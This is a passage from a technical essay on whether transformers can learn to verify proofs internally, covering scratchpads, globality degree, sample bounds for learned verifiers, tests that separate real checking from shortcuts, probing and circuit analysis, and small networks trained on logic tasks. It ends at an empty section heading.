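A chain of thought, also called a scratchpad, extends what a transformer can compute but does not guarantee that it will learn to use the scratchpad. Abbe and colleagues extend their theorem to show that a network still fails on their version of the cycle task when it can write a scratchpad of polynomial length but gets no training signal about what to put there. They conjecture that this holds generally.

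The barrier disappears if the training data include useful intermediate steps. For example, the parity of k chosen bits from a longer string has globality degree k when k is at most half the string's length, because knowing any k − 1 of the bits doesn't help predict the answer. If the scratchpad records the running parity after each bit, every entry depends on only two earlier tokens, the previous entry and the next bit. For the cycle task, the scratchpad can list the vertices along a path from one of the two vertices until the path either reaches the other or returns to the start. That reduces the globality degree to 3, and transformers learned the task easily.

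They did not necessarily learn a procedure that works at any length. A model trained on walks of six steps failed on walks of twelve, even though the graphs had the same number of vertices. Abbe and colleagues fixed this with an *inductive scratchpad*, in which the network generates each state from only the question and the previous state. This restriction let it take more steps than it had taken in training. For parity, a network trained on up to 30 bits could handle 50 or 55, depending on its random starting weights.

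To check proofs in writing, a model therefore needs a source of useful intermediate steps as well as space to write. A model already trained on worked arguments has such a source, so the negative results about unsupervised scratchpads apply less to it than to a network that starts from nothing. The experiment with walks still suggests that a model may learn to check proofs of the usual length without learning a rule it can repeat.

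### How many tokens reveal a bad step?

Deciding whether a statement follows from a large set of implications can be as global as the cycle task. Checking a fully written proof is less global, because a fault can be visible in one line and the lines it cites. We can use the definition of the globality degree to work out how much this helps.

Take formal proofs of m lines in the axiom system with K, S and modus ponens. Each line, including its justification, fills w token positions. Half of the proofs are valid. In each invalid proof, exactly one line fails its check, and it is equally likely to be any of the m lines.

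1. Pick any line after the first. In an invalid proof, it is the bad line with probability 1/m.
2. The line claims to be an axiom or to follow from two particular earlier lines. There are at most m² such justifications, so at least one of them accounts for 1/m² or more of the cases where this line is bad. Pick that justification.
3. Let S be the positions of the line and of any earlier lines it cites under that justification. S has at most 3w positions.
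4. With probability at least 1/2 × 1/m × 1/m² = 1/(2m³), the tokens in S show a line that fails its check. A valid proof never contains one, so in these cases the label is certain.
5. Before seeing any tokens, the label is uncertain by one bit. Certainty in a share q of cases gives at least q bits of mutual information. Here q shrinks only polynomially with the length of the proof, so the definition is satisfied.

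The globality degree is therefore at most 3w, however many lines the proof has. This bound is an inference from the definition, and Abbe and colleagues don't discuss proof checking of this kind. If their conjecture is right, a model could at least begin to learn the task in training.

For proofs of 100 lines, the argument guarantees an accuracy of only 50.00005 percent, barely better than chance. A transformer should get a much stronger signal, because attention can fetch the cited lines wherever they are and the same weights apply the rule at every line. But a network can beat chance and still be far from sound. If it checked modus ponens perfectly but never checked the axioms, it would catch many random faults and still accept any false statement presented as an axiom.

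A low globality degree also makes shortcuts easier to learn. Replacing line 4 of the five-line proof with A → (B → A) introduced a letter that the valid proof did not contain. If all the invalid examples were like that, the model could learn to detect them by counting letters, without comparing any lines. A low degree shows that an accessible signal exists, but that signal may or may not come from checking the proof.

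A low globality degree doesn't guarantee that training succeeds either. The definition treats token counts as already known, so the parity of a whole string has a globality degree of zero, yet the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained failed on parity. They had better results with small transformers on two tasks closer to proof checking, and in both cases the models generalised to longer inputs. One task was to look up earlier tokens by their content several times in succession, as a checker must do to find its premises. The other was to decide which of two symbols was in the majority, which requires averaging over the whole input, much as the five-line checker averaged its error marks. However, the best position codes differed between the tasks, and a proof checker would need both abilities in the same network.

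The bound depends on the proof stating everything explicitly. If the formulas get longer as the proof does, w is no longer constant. An informal proof may assume a ≠ 0 in one case and use it fifty lines later in another, so a reader has to know which assumptions still apply. If a proof leaves out a chain of implications, checking the gap requires the same kind of path search that makes the cycle task hard.

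### What would favour a checker

Labels can focus training on individual steps. If a hundred-line proof is labelled only as invalid, the network has to infer which line is wrong. If the label marks the first faulty step, each step up to and including that one becomes a separate example, labelled valid or invalid, and later steps can be ignored. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of learning from such labels. In its framework, a verifier takes a problem and a sequence of steps and decides whether the last step is legitimate given the ones before it. Running the verifier on each step in turn either accepts the proof or locates the first fault.

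Difficult negative examples also help. An invalid proof by a weak student may differ from a textbook proof in length, tone and notation, and the model could use any of these as a shortcut. A better negative example is a correct proof with one step changed. The two versions of the division proof, with and without the rectangle, are also a useful pair, because a rule that only checks for division by a variable gets one of them wrong. Such examples serve the same purpose as the disconnected graphs used by Ye and colleagues.

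A checker may also need only small weights. Developers often train with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so favours procedures that produce confident correct answers with small weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma and colleagues used this idea to explain *grokking*, in which a small network fits its training examples perfectly and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. A circuit, meaning a part of the network that carries out one procedure, needs larger weights for each extra example if it memorises them. A general circuit doesn't, so weight decay favours it once the dataset is large enough.

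Their experiments with one-layer transformers supported this account. The memorising circuit became less efficient as the dataset grew, but the general circuit did not. They also confirmed a prediction about "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise stops doing so after further training on a smaller dataset. The change happened abruptly around the predicted critical dataset size.

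A shortcut is harder to displace than a list of memorised cases, because a rule like "accept if the proof mentions ≠ 0" costs the same for a million proofs as for ten. What grows is the cost of its exceptions. Suppose a shortcut costs s units of weight and misjudges a share ε of N training proofs, that memorising each exception costs k, and that a checker costs c. If these costs simply add up, the checker is cheaper when

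s + εNk > c.

More data helps only if ε is above zero. If the shortcut judges every training proof correctly and is more efficient than the checker, adding similar proofs won't make the checker the more efficient of the two. This extension of the efficiency argument and the gradient calculation both imply that it would help to collect proofs the shortcut gets wrong.

### How many examples would soundness take?

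Balcan and colleagues calculate how many examples are enough to learn a verifier to a given standard. They assume that the correct verifier is among H candidates and, in the simplest setting, that the learner picks any candidate that fits all the training data.

A *simple verifier* learns from random proofs, each labelled either correct or with its first faulty step. Its goal is an error rate of at most ε on new proofs from the same source. A candidate with a higher error rate than that fits M random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^M. Adding this up over all the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no such candidate survives if

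M ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If 1,000 yes-or-no choices describe a candidate, the number of candidates, H, is 2^1000. About 70,000 labelled proofs are then enough for an error rate of 1 percent with 99 percent confidence. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the same formula gives about a trillion proofs, so the guarantee has little practical use. Real training may need far fewer than this worst case.

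A more serious weakness of simple verifiers is that their guarantee covers only proofs from the training distribution. A model that learns that its proof fails at step 12 will change step 12 and try again, and the new proof comes from a different distribution. Repeated attempts are a problem even without this shift. If a verifier wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a hundred, and a model submits 300 independent invalid proofs, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 95 percent.

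A *trustable verifier* has to meet a higher standard. On most problems, it must reject every faulty proof, wherever the proof comes from. Balcan and colleagues show that the number of training examples needed to learn one depends on how many correct proofs each problem has.

| Goal | Training data | What the verifier does on new problems | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple verifier | Random proofs labelled correct or with the first faulty step | Makes few errors on proofs from the same source | Proportional to log H |
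| Trustable verifier, few correct proofs | Problems with all their reference proofs | On most problems, accepts every reference proof and nothing else | Proportional to log H |
| Trustable verifier, many correct proofs | Problems with one random correct proof each | On most problems, accepts most correct proofs and no faulty one | Proportional to H |

When each problem has only a few reference proofs, the learner can make its own negative examples. It follows each reference proof and, at every point, labels as wrong any step that departs from the references. This makes soundness easier to achieve, but the verifier will reject valid proofs that are missing from the references. The method also assumes a finite set of possible steps, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ steps of just five tokens. A developer could sample only a tiny fraction of these as negatives, while the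 guarantee assumes that all of them are used.

If every problem has exactly one reference proof and the set of steps is small, one can use such a verifier to write the proof by trying each possible first step until the verifier accepts one, then repeating this for each later step. The verifier must therefore distinguish the valid steps that lead to the solution from those that don't, which requires more than checking whether a step follows and makes the verifier as hard to learn as a proof writer.

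Ordinary mathematics is closer to the last row of the table, since most theorems have many correct proofs and a textbook gives one. Here the learner keeps every candidate that accepts all the proofs it has seen, and accepts a new proof only if all those candidates accept it. The correct verifier is always among them, so the learner never accepts a faulty proof. But the number of examples needed grows with H itself, so 2^1000 candidates would require far too many.

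Balcan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this limitation in general. They divide the possible proofs of a problem into H groups, exactly one of which is faulty, and each candidate verifier rejects a different group. A correct proof shows only that its own group is sound. If a learner has seen proofs from a quarter of the groups, it can accept half of the correct proofs only by accepting some unseen groups, and the faulty group may well be among them.

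The number of proofs needed falls back to log H if, for any two candidates, the rule that accepts only what both accept is also a candidate. Suppose there are n possible axioms and each candidate accepts exactly the proofs that use only axioms from a particular subset. There are 2ⁿ candidates, but the learner needs a number of proofs proportional to n, because it can accept the axioms it has seen in correct proofs and reject the rest. Correct examples alone are enough here, which is another exception to the imitation argument. This exception depends on the learner rejecting whatever it hasn't seen, and nothing in next-token training makes a network reject unfamiliar rules.

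These bounds don't show whether gradient descent would find the verifier. There are 2^100 ways to choose a subset of 100 bits, so by the counting argument for simple verifiers, about 7,400 labelled strings are enough to learn the parity of an unknown subset with 99 percent accuracy and confidence. Yet according to earlier work that Abbe and colleagues cite, standard training cannot learn such parities in polynomial time once the size of the subset grows with the length of the string. Labels on individual steps therefore matter as much for helping gradient descent find the verifier as for reducing the number of proofs needed, because the validity of a fully written step depends on a few lines, whereas the parity of a large subset depends on every bit in it.

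## Which observations would tell a checker from a good guesser?

A checker and a good shortcut give mostly the same verdicts on ordinary proofs, so a high score is weak evidence for either. To tell them apart, researchers need proofs on which the two would disagree. They can make these by changing a proof's logic with almost no change to its appearance, or by changing only its appearance.

### Small logical changes and large cosmetic ones

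Suppose a theorem assumes a < b and c > 0, and its proof includes the step "multiplying by c gives ac < bc". Changing the assumption to c ≥ 0 makes the proof invalid, because c may now be zero. An internal verifier should accept the first version and reject the second. A shortcut based on layout, vocabulary or the names of rules will usually give both versions the same verdict, because those features are almost identical in both. That verdict is right for exactly one version, so the shortcut should score about 50 percent on such pairs.

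If "c > 0" is more common before a step like this, a model could reject the second version merely because it looks odd. A fair test therefore includes pairs in which ≥ is the right symbol, such as a claim about every c ≥ 0 whose proof wrongly begins "let c > 0". The original proofs also have to be sound. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail in real proofs, such as a quantifier or the direction of an inequality, and asked models to find the bad line. Accuracy could also suffer on unaltered proofs, which the researchers attributed to noise in the dataset or false alarms.

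A researcher can also rewrite proofs without changing their validity, putting a valid one into clumsy prose and an invalid one into polished prose. A verifier should still judge both correctly. A model that favors polished prose will get both wrong, and so can score well below 50 percent, which is hard to explain by lack of skill alone.

Some models that grade proofs show a slight preference of this kind. *QEDBENCH* (2026) measured how the density of LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, correlates with the scores models gave to university-level proofs. The correlation was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, but close to zero for GPT-5.2 Pro. Even 0.17 corresponds to only about 3 percent of the variation in scores, and the densely written proofs may have been better. Writing the same proof in two styles avoids that problem, but the clumsy version must keep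 every inference, because a checker would be right to reject a proof that was missing one.

Another cosmetic change is to replace meaningful terms with meaningless ones. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) took 40 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) and gave each a version with invented nouns such as "blargs" and "zimons". The logical form stays the same, so a verifier should give both versions the same verdict. A model that normally judges by whether the conclusion sounds true can't use that shortcut on the invented nouns.

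Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used arguments with real words and varied their validity separately from the truth of their conclusions. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid if there are any canines, though its conclusion is false. Answering directly, Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61 percent of those with a false one. On invalid arguments, it was right 98 percent of the time when the conclusion was false and 68 percent when it was true. A model that judged only by the truth of the conclusion would have scored zero on valid arguments with false conclusions and invalid arguments with true ones, so Qwen apparently combined plausibility with something related to form.

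Renaming a term can remove information that a proof legitimately uses. If "prime" becomes "blarg", nobody can check "every blarg above 2 is odd" unless the prompt defines "blarg".

### New rules, longer proofs and the faulty line

A prompt can also supply the rules. The five-line proof of A → A used the axiom schemes K and S. If the prompt lists only S, lines 2 and 4 are no longer justified, although both are still true whatever A stands for. A verifier that applies the stated rules should stop at line 2, while a shortcut that accepts familiar or true-looking lines would continue. A model could fail this test and still contain a checker whose rules are fixed in its weights. Passing is weaker evidence of a checker if the supposedly new rules closely resemble textbook rules.

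In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a small language defined in the prompt. One of its rules, "left-and", extracts the left half of a conjunction. A DeepSeek model used it to get C from A & C, and GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake with a rule for "if and only if". C does follow from A & C, but left-and gives only A, so a kernel must reject the step. The error matters less for an internal verifier of informal proofs, which has to judge whether the conclusion follows.

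A sudden drop in accuracy on proofs longer than those in training would count against the model being a verifier. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that models' accuracy at locating errors dropped abruptly as proofs got longer. In another of their experiments, models failed to trace long unbranched chains of links, but all of them were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the links in order. A failure on long proofs may therefore come from trouble finding the premises rather than trouble applying the rule. Placing the relevant premises next to the step would help distinguish the two explanations. The test is harder to apply to commercial models because outsiders rarely know how long the training proofs were.

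A model is much less likely to guess the right answer if it must also find the faulty line. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave 24 models 300 proofs averaging 31 lines, half of them valid, and asked for a verdict on each proof and the first error in any invalid one. Flipping a coin for the verdict and picking a line at random would get 50 percent of the verdicts right but only about 26 percent of the full answers. GPT-4o scored 51 and 23 percent, about what guessing would produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97 and 94 percent, so it must have used information about where the errors were.

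A model using a shortcut can still find a bad line if that line looks out of place. The pair with c > 0 and c ≥ 0 guards against this because the altered symbol is in the theorem's assumptions but the step that fails is the multiplication, so a model that only detects odd text would point to the wrong place. With informal proofs, graders may also disagree about whether the fault lies in a missing assumption or in the step that needed it.

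Researchers can ask a model the same question about its own work. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that models often write a bad inference into a proof and then reject that inference when they see it alone. Such a model can check inferences to some extent, but does not reliably do so while writing.

### A judge that scores 90 percent and 55 percent

The numbers in this example are invented. A model judges ordinary proofs with 90 percent accuracy. On 200 one-symbol pairs, or 400 proofs, its accuracy falls to 55 percent. If it gives both members of a pair the same verdict, it gets one right. If it distinguishes them, it gets either both right or both wrong. With R pairs entirely right and W entirely wrong out of N, its accuracy is

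1/2 + (R − W)/(2N).

A score of 55 percent on 200 pairs therefore means that R exceeds W by 20, which can happen in very different ways.

| Possible judge | Same verdict on both | Both right | Both wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut plus one reliable narrow check | 180 | 20 | 0 | 55% |
| Nearly random response to the changed symbol | 0 | 110 | 90 | 55% |
| Verifier with independent errors on 10% of proofs | 36 | 162 | 2 | 90% |

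A model that relied only on a shortcut would be expected to score about 50 percent, and its 90 percent on ordinary proofs would come from features that usually accompany validity. The result is close to 50 percent, but its interpretation depends on how many pairs the model got right and how many it got the wrong way round. If it never got a pair the wrong way round, chance is a very poor explanation for the 20 it got right. If it got 110 right and 90 wrong, chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 18 percent of the time.

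Someone who believes the model has a general verifier must explain why its accuracy falls by 35 percentage points. Perhaps the pairs use mathematics that the model doesn't know, or it overlooks single symbols. Stating the relevant rule in the prompt would test the first explanation, and asking the model to copy out the assumptions would test the second. If accuracy stays at 55 percent, both explanations fail. If it rises to 90 percent only when the model can write before answering, the model depends on written checking.

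The first row of the table describes a patchwork of checks. For example, a network might reliably check for division by zero but not check the order of quantifiers. It would pass the division pairs in both versions and under any renaming, but fail elsewhere. An average over all the pairs hides this, so researchers should report results for each rule and each field. A patchwork should be near perfect on some and near chance on others, while a noisy general verifier should make errors across all of them.

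### Taking away the scratchpad

None of these tests shows where the checking takes place. To find out, a researcher can require the model to give its verdict as the first token after the proof, then allow 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens of text before the verdict and compare accuracy. For steps that can be checked in one forward pass, an internal verifier should do well without any text and improve little with it. A model that relies on written checking should start near chance and improve once it has room to write out the relevant check. A model that uses a shortcut should score about the same at every length.

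Longer text also gives the model more computation, whatever the text contains. The comparison therefore needs a control that replaces the check with filler, or with a written check of an unrelated proof, of the same length in tokens. If accuracy improves just as much with filler, the content of the check did not cause the improvement.

In the syllogism study, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared direct answers with answers given after a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 82 to 95 percent overall, and from 61 to 93 percent on valid arguments with false conclusions. Most of the model's resistance to misleading content thus appeared only when it could write out its reasoning. Its direct answers were still better than plausibility alone would allow, but this is modest evidence for internal checking, because classical syllogisms have only 64 combinations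 of premises, few enough for a model to memorise which ones yield a valid conclusion.

A poor direct answer can also mislead, because a model that has learned to reason at length may handle an immediate verdict badly when the format is unfamiliar. Some companies hide the reasoning text, as OpenAI did with the o3 model that Rameshkumar and colleagues tested, so outsiders can't inspect or edit it. The proof may also include some of the checking. If it contains the sentence "note that c is not zero", a model can use that fact without having worked it out.

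### What a probe can show

Behavioural tests don't show which internal procedure produced a verdict, so researchers also look at activations. A probe, which is a classifier trained on those activations, may separate valid steps from faulty ones even if the model contains no verifier, because the probe may have memorised its examples or learned the task itself.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a safeguard in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task keeps the same inputs but gives them arbitrary labels. For proofs, each distinct line could receive a random label that it keeps wherever it recurs. The network had no reason to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them must be memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

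selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 95 percent on validity and 90 percent on random labels has a selectivity, the gap between the two scores, of 5 points. A probe that scores 88 and 55 percent has a selectivity of 33 points and is better evidence, despite its lower accuracy. According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), linear probes tend to be more selective than non-linear ones.

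Selectivity can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one method scored 74 percent on a control task, but much less when random weights replaced the trained model's. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so low selectivity can understate what a network encodes. A highly selective probe may still rely on shortcuts, because the activations may encode proof length or notation, which can correlate with validity. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked test questions, adds a second baseline: the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets. A validity probe should likewise beat a classifier given only lengths, symbols and phrases. If a linear probe fails to detect validity, that shows only that validity isn't linearly readable at the chosen point.

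### From readable to used

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't establish whether the network uses the information the probe detects. To test this, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation behind "invalid" verdicts from the average behind "valid" ones, then added or subtracted the resulting vector as the model ran. In late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, this flipped nearly every verdict. But a direction can control the verdict without representing validity alone. A vector taken from judgements of whether statements were true could also flip verdicts on validity, and its cosine similarity to the validity vector was roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. For two control concepts, harmlessness and whether one category includes another, the similarity to validity was between −0.17 and 0.13.

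Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined claims that particular attention heads carry out particular computations. The study separates four findings:

- *Necessity*: removing the head damages the behaviour.
- *Decodability*: a probe can read the task from its activation.
- *Same-prompt repair*: restoring the original activation undoes the damage.
- *Cross-prompt transfer*: moving the activation into another prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's computation there.

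Quirke tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Removing five of Qwen's heads cut the probability of the correct answer in time arithmetic to about a sixth, a far larger drop than on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. Quirke then moved that activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. A control activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying general context and nothing specific to addition.

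The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and no head passed it cleanly. The method could detect some portable states, since inserting a known task vector into a prompt that left the task open raised success from 27 to 80 percent. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke therefore does not conclude that portable states are absent.

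The same test applies to any claim to have found a network's check for division by zero. Copying the supposed "divisor may be zero" state into the model as it processes a valid proof should make it reject the division there. Copying in a state from a similarly worded proof with a safe divisor, or from a proof with a different kind of error, should not have this effect.

Researchers often go further and look for the whole circuit behind a behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, show that one behaviour may have many circuits. Their main example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Each circuit got every example right on its own. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections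 and shared 96. Across 20 such searches, the circuits had 11 connections in common.

They extracted a circuit of three connections from that common core, and it scored 87 percent on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. Disabling one component at a time would therefore not have revealed their importance. Searches that excluded all three connections found no good circuit for the whole task, but found good ones for each of its two sentence patterns separately. Likewise, what looks like one mechanism for checking proofs could be several, each for a different kind of step.

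Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits as meaningful, but as some among many possible explanations. It is less clear that the intact model uses each of them. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, notes that a circuit optimised only to produce the right answers may not be the mechanism the model uses. Somani proposes stating a circuit claim precisely enough for a solver to check, by specifying a fixed set of inputs, a reference program that the circuit must match, and changes that should or should not affect the output. For a proof checker, the reference could be a kernel's output on every step in a finite collection.

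Somani verified a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks on 1,280 prompts, but only in a GPT-2-scale model modified for the purpose. In a much smaller model, Somani replaced attention heads with explicit programs and retrained the rest. Ordinary retraining restored the behaviour without using the programs. A developer who installed a proof checker by hand would therefore need to disable it after training and see whether the verdicts change.

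## What have small networks trained on logic learned?

In a small artificial task, researchers know the correct rule exactly and can change the examples without changing the rule, which makes it easier to detect when a network has learned a shortcut instead. They have used logic puzzles, family trees, simple machines and a small programming language. The networks in these experiments derive answers from given premises rather than check derivations written by someone else. The two tasks overlap when a proof skips steps, because the checker must then derive the missing ones.

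### Clues that come with the logic

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, gave logic puzzles to BERT, an early language model from Google. A typical puzzle might contain the premises that Alice is kind, that anyone kind is happy, and that anyone happy and brave is famous, followed by the question of whether they prove that Alice is famous. They don't, because nothing shows that she is brave. Each puzzle used between 5 and 30 adjectives and needed at most six steps.

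The researchers first showed that BERT can represent a correct procedure for solving the puzzles. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions are already met. This network solved every puzzle that needed at most ten steps.

They then trained BERT to answer yes or no to puzzles generated in two ways. The rule-first method draws facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The label-first method decides which adjectives are true and then draws rules that fit. Either method can produce any puzzle of this kind, so a network that had learned the rule for solving them should do well on both. The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of steps a puzzle needs.

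| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-first with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

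One cause was the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer is more often yes when a puzzle has many rules. The answer was yes for 93 percent of rule-first puzzles with 80 rules. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the answers for each number of rules up to 80, accuracy on six-step label-first puzzles rose from 57 to 68 percent. But other clues remained, such as the average length of a rule. Balancing the answers for even one combination of clue values required at least 5.5 times as many puzzles for one clue, 20 times as many for two and 56 times as many for three.

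These clues follow from the logic and would appear in almost any collection of puzzles. Proof length is a similar clue in proof checking. If every line has a small chance of being wrong, long proofs are wrong more often, so a network can predict validity from length alone.

Abbe et al. and Ye et al. later found a similar reliance on counts in their experiments. Ye et al. remedied it by leaving out examples too deep for the network, but that remedy does not apply to BERT, because the version with hand-set weights had more layers than it needed.

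### Right answers without a sound derivation

In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) also had networks write out the derivation. The networks were trained on CLUTRR, a benchmark of short family stories. For example, given that Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Florence is Gregorio's sister, the task might be to work out how Florence is related to Betty. Transformers with about 2.5 million parameters learned, through next-token prediction, to continue each story with a proof and an answer. Software then checked each proof against the rules of kinship.

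The training stories contained two, four or six stated relations. On the benchmark's original split, the networks scored about 99 percent at those lengths and about 0 percent at all others. The high score meant little because nearly every proof step in the test stories of those lengths also appeared in the training set. Gontier and colleagues cut the number of names to 20, so that the networks saw every individual fact in training but few of the complete proofs. Most versions of the network could then answer questions about stories with three or five relations when the stories used simple template sentences. Accuracy still fell on stories with seven to ten relations, and the networks could not reliably write valid proofs at any length missing from training, including three and five.

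On the template stories, networks that answered without writing a proof tended to do better than those that wrote one first. Among the networks that wrote proofs, those that started from the final inference and worked backward gave better answers but wrote fewer valid proofs than those that worked forward. Gontier and colleagues suggest this is because the first step of a backward proof contains the answer, which makes it easy to find. Even when they gave the network a correct proof, so that it only had to copy the answer, accuracy fell as the proof got longer. So the written proofs did little to check the answers. They also suggest that the networks without proofs had efficient internal strategies, but the failure on longer stories makes it unlikely that these networks had learned a general procedure.

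A network can also score perfectly without making the comparison that a proof checker is built to make. In *Transformer Models for Type Inference in the Simply Typed Lambda Calculus*, Miranda, Fulton and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer to work out the types of programs in a minimal language of variables, functions and function calls. The language is close to the earlier system with the axioms K and S, because its types can serve as formulas and its programs as their proofs, as in Lean. A function call then corresponds to modus ponens, because applying a function of type P → Q to an argument of type P gives a result of type Q.

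The transformer had three encoder and three decoder layers and learned from programs paired with their types. It reached 99 to 100 percent accuracy on programs whose types did not occur in training. Success depended heavily on the training method. Accuracy on the training set never passed 31 percent with Adam, a common optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001, but it reached 100 percent in about two hours with another optimiser, Adafactor. Miranda and colleagues did not test programs more deeply nested than those in training, and they conjectured that the network would fail on them.

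However, every program in the dataset had a valid type, because the generator chose a type first and then built a program to match. The network could therefore find the type of a call from the function alone. If the function has type P → Q, the call has type Q, and the network doesn't need to check that the argument has type P. In a proof, that would mean applying modus ponens without checking the premise. To find out whether the network compares the argument's type with the type the function expects, researchers would need to include invalid programs and give the network the option to reject them. The type checker that Zhai and colleagues later constructed makes this comparison, but they set its weights by hand.

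### A memorised count in place of a rule

A network may also find a genuine method that works only on the range of inputs it has seen. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to simulate 19 finite-state machines, which read one symbol at a time and update their state. The machine for parity has two states and switches between them whenever it reads a 1.

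The transformers resembled GPT-2, had between 1 and 16 layers, and were trained on random strings of 100 symbols. The training data gave the correct state after every symbol. Training was unstable, but for every machine the best of 20 runs scored above 99 percent on new strings. These labels may explain why Liu and colleagues succeeded on parity where Altabaa and colleagues did not. When Liu and colleagues hid many of the states in a task about rearranging five objects, transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution, but a recurrent network still found one.

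Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for any solution that needs far fewer layers than the machine needs steps, even if the solution is exact. In practice, a partly learned version of such a solution can also fail like a shortcut in the ordinary sense. To compute parity, attention can add up the 1s, and a feed-forward layer can then convert the total to odd or even. But the feed-forward layer may memorise the right answer for each total in the training data. A random string of 100 bits almost always has between 35 and 65 ones, so a million such strings would almost certainly not include one with 80. Accuracy fell on totals that were rare in training, as expected if the layer had memorised answers. It also fell on longer strings.

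Researchers solved the problem by letting the transformer write down the state after each symbol and biasing its attention toward recent tokens. Each forward pass then had to make only one update, and accuracy stayed perfect on longer strings and on strings with unusual numbers of 1s. The inductive scratchpad of Abbe and colleagues later gave similar results over a smaller range. In both methods the network checks in writing, and researchers had to choose a restriction that made it reuse the same step.

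### Generalising long after memorising

Zhang and colleagues stopped training BERT after 20 passes through the data, which may have been too early for grokking. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied grokking in a task where the network had to combine two facts.

Researchers created 2,000 fictional entities with 20 random facts each. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on these facts and on a sample of conclusions that combined two facts, such as the birth year of someone's wife. Each question gave only the first entity and the two relations, so the network had to recall both facts from its weights and combine them in a single forward pass.

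The network fitted over 99 percent of its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had never answered more than 9.2 percent of the held-out conclusions correctly. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all of them correctly.

Wang and colleagues traced the change by swapping activations between questions and seeing whether the prediction differed. Even before grokking, an activation in the middle layers represented the entity that links the two facts, but it had very little effect on the answer. A probe could therefore have found the entity before the network was using it. During grokking, the upper layers learned to look up the second fact from this entity.

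This fits the account of grokking in which weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. To memorise the conclusions as well as the facts, the network would have to store about 310,000 items, while the two-step procedure needs at most two copies of the 40,000 basic facts. Varma and colleagues had emphasised the size of the dataset, but Wang and colleagues found that adding data made no difference if the ratio of conclusions to basic facts stayed the same. A higher ratio made the network generalise sooner. With 18 conclusions per basic fact, it reached 96.7 percent on held-out conclusions before it had finished fitting the training set.

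The learned procedure was still not general. Wang and colleagues had set aside 5 percent of the basic facts, training the network on the facts themselves but not on any conclusions drawn from them. The network never learned to combine these facts, even after two million steps, because storing them in its upper layers would not have reduced the training loss. In a second task, where the network compared a property of two entities, it did generalise to facts set aside in this way. This may be because neither lookup in that task depends on the result of the other.

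If the same limitation affects a model that checks proofs using lemmas stored in its weights, the model might fail to recognise a valid step that combines two lemmas, even when it has stored both. This should be less of a problem for premises written in the proof, since attention can retrieve them at any layer.

It is unclear whether much longer training would have helped BERT with the logic puzzles, because a rule based on the number of premises doesn't grow with the data the way a store of memorised conclusions does.

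### A layer proved correct at every size

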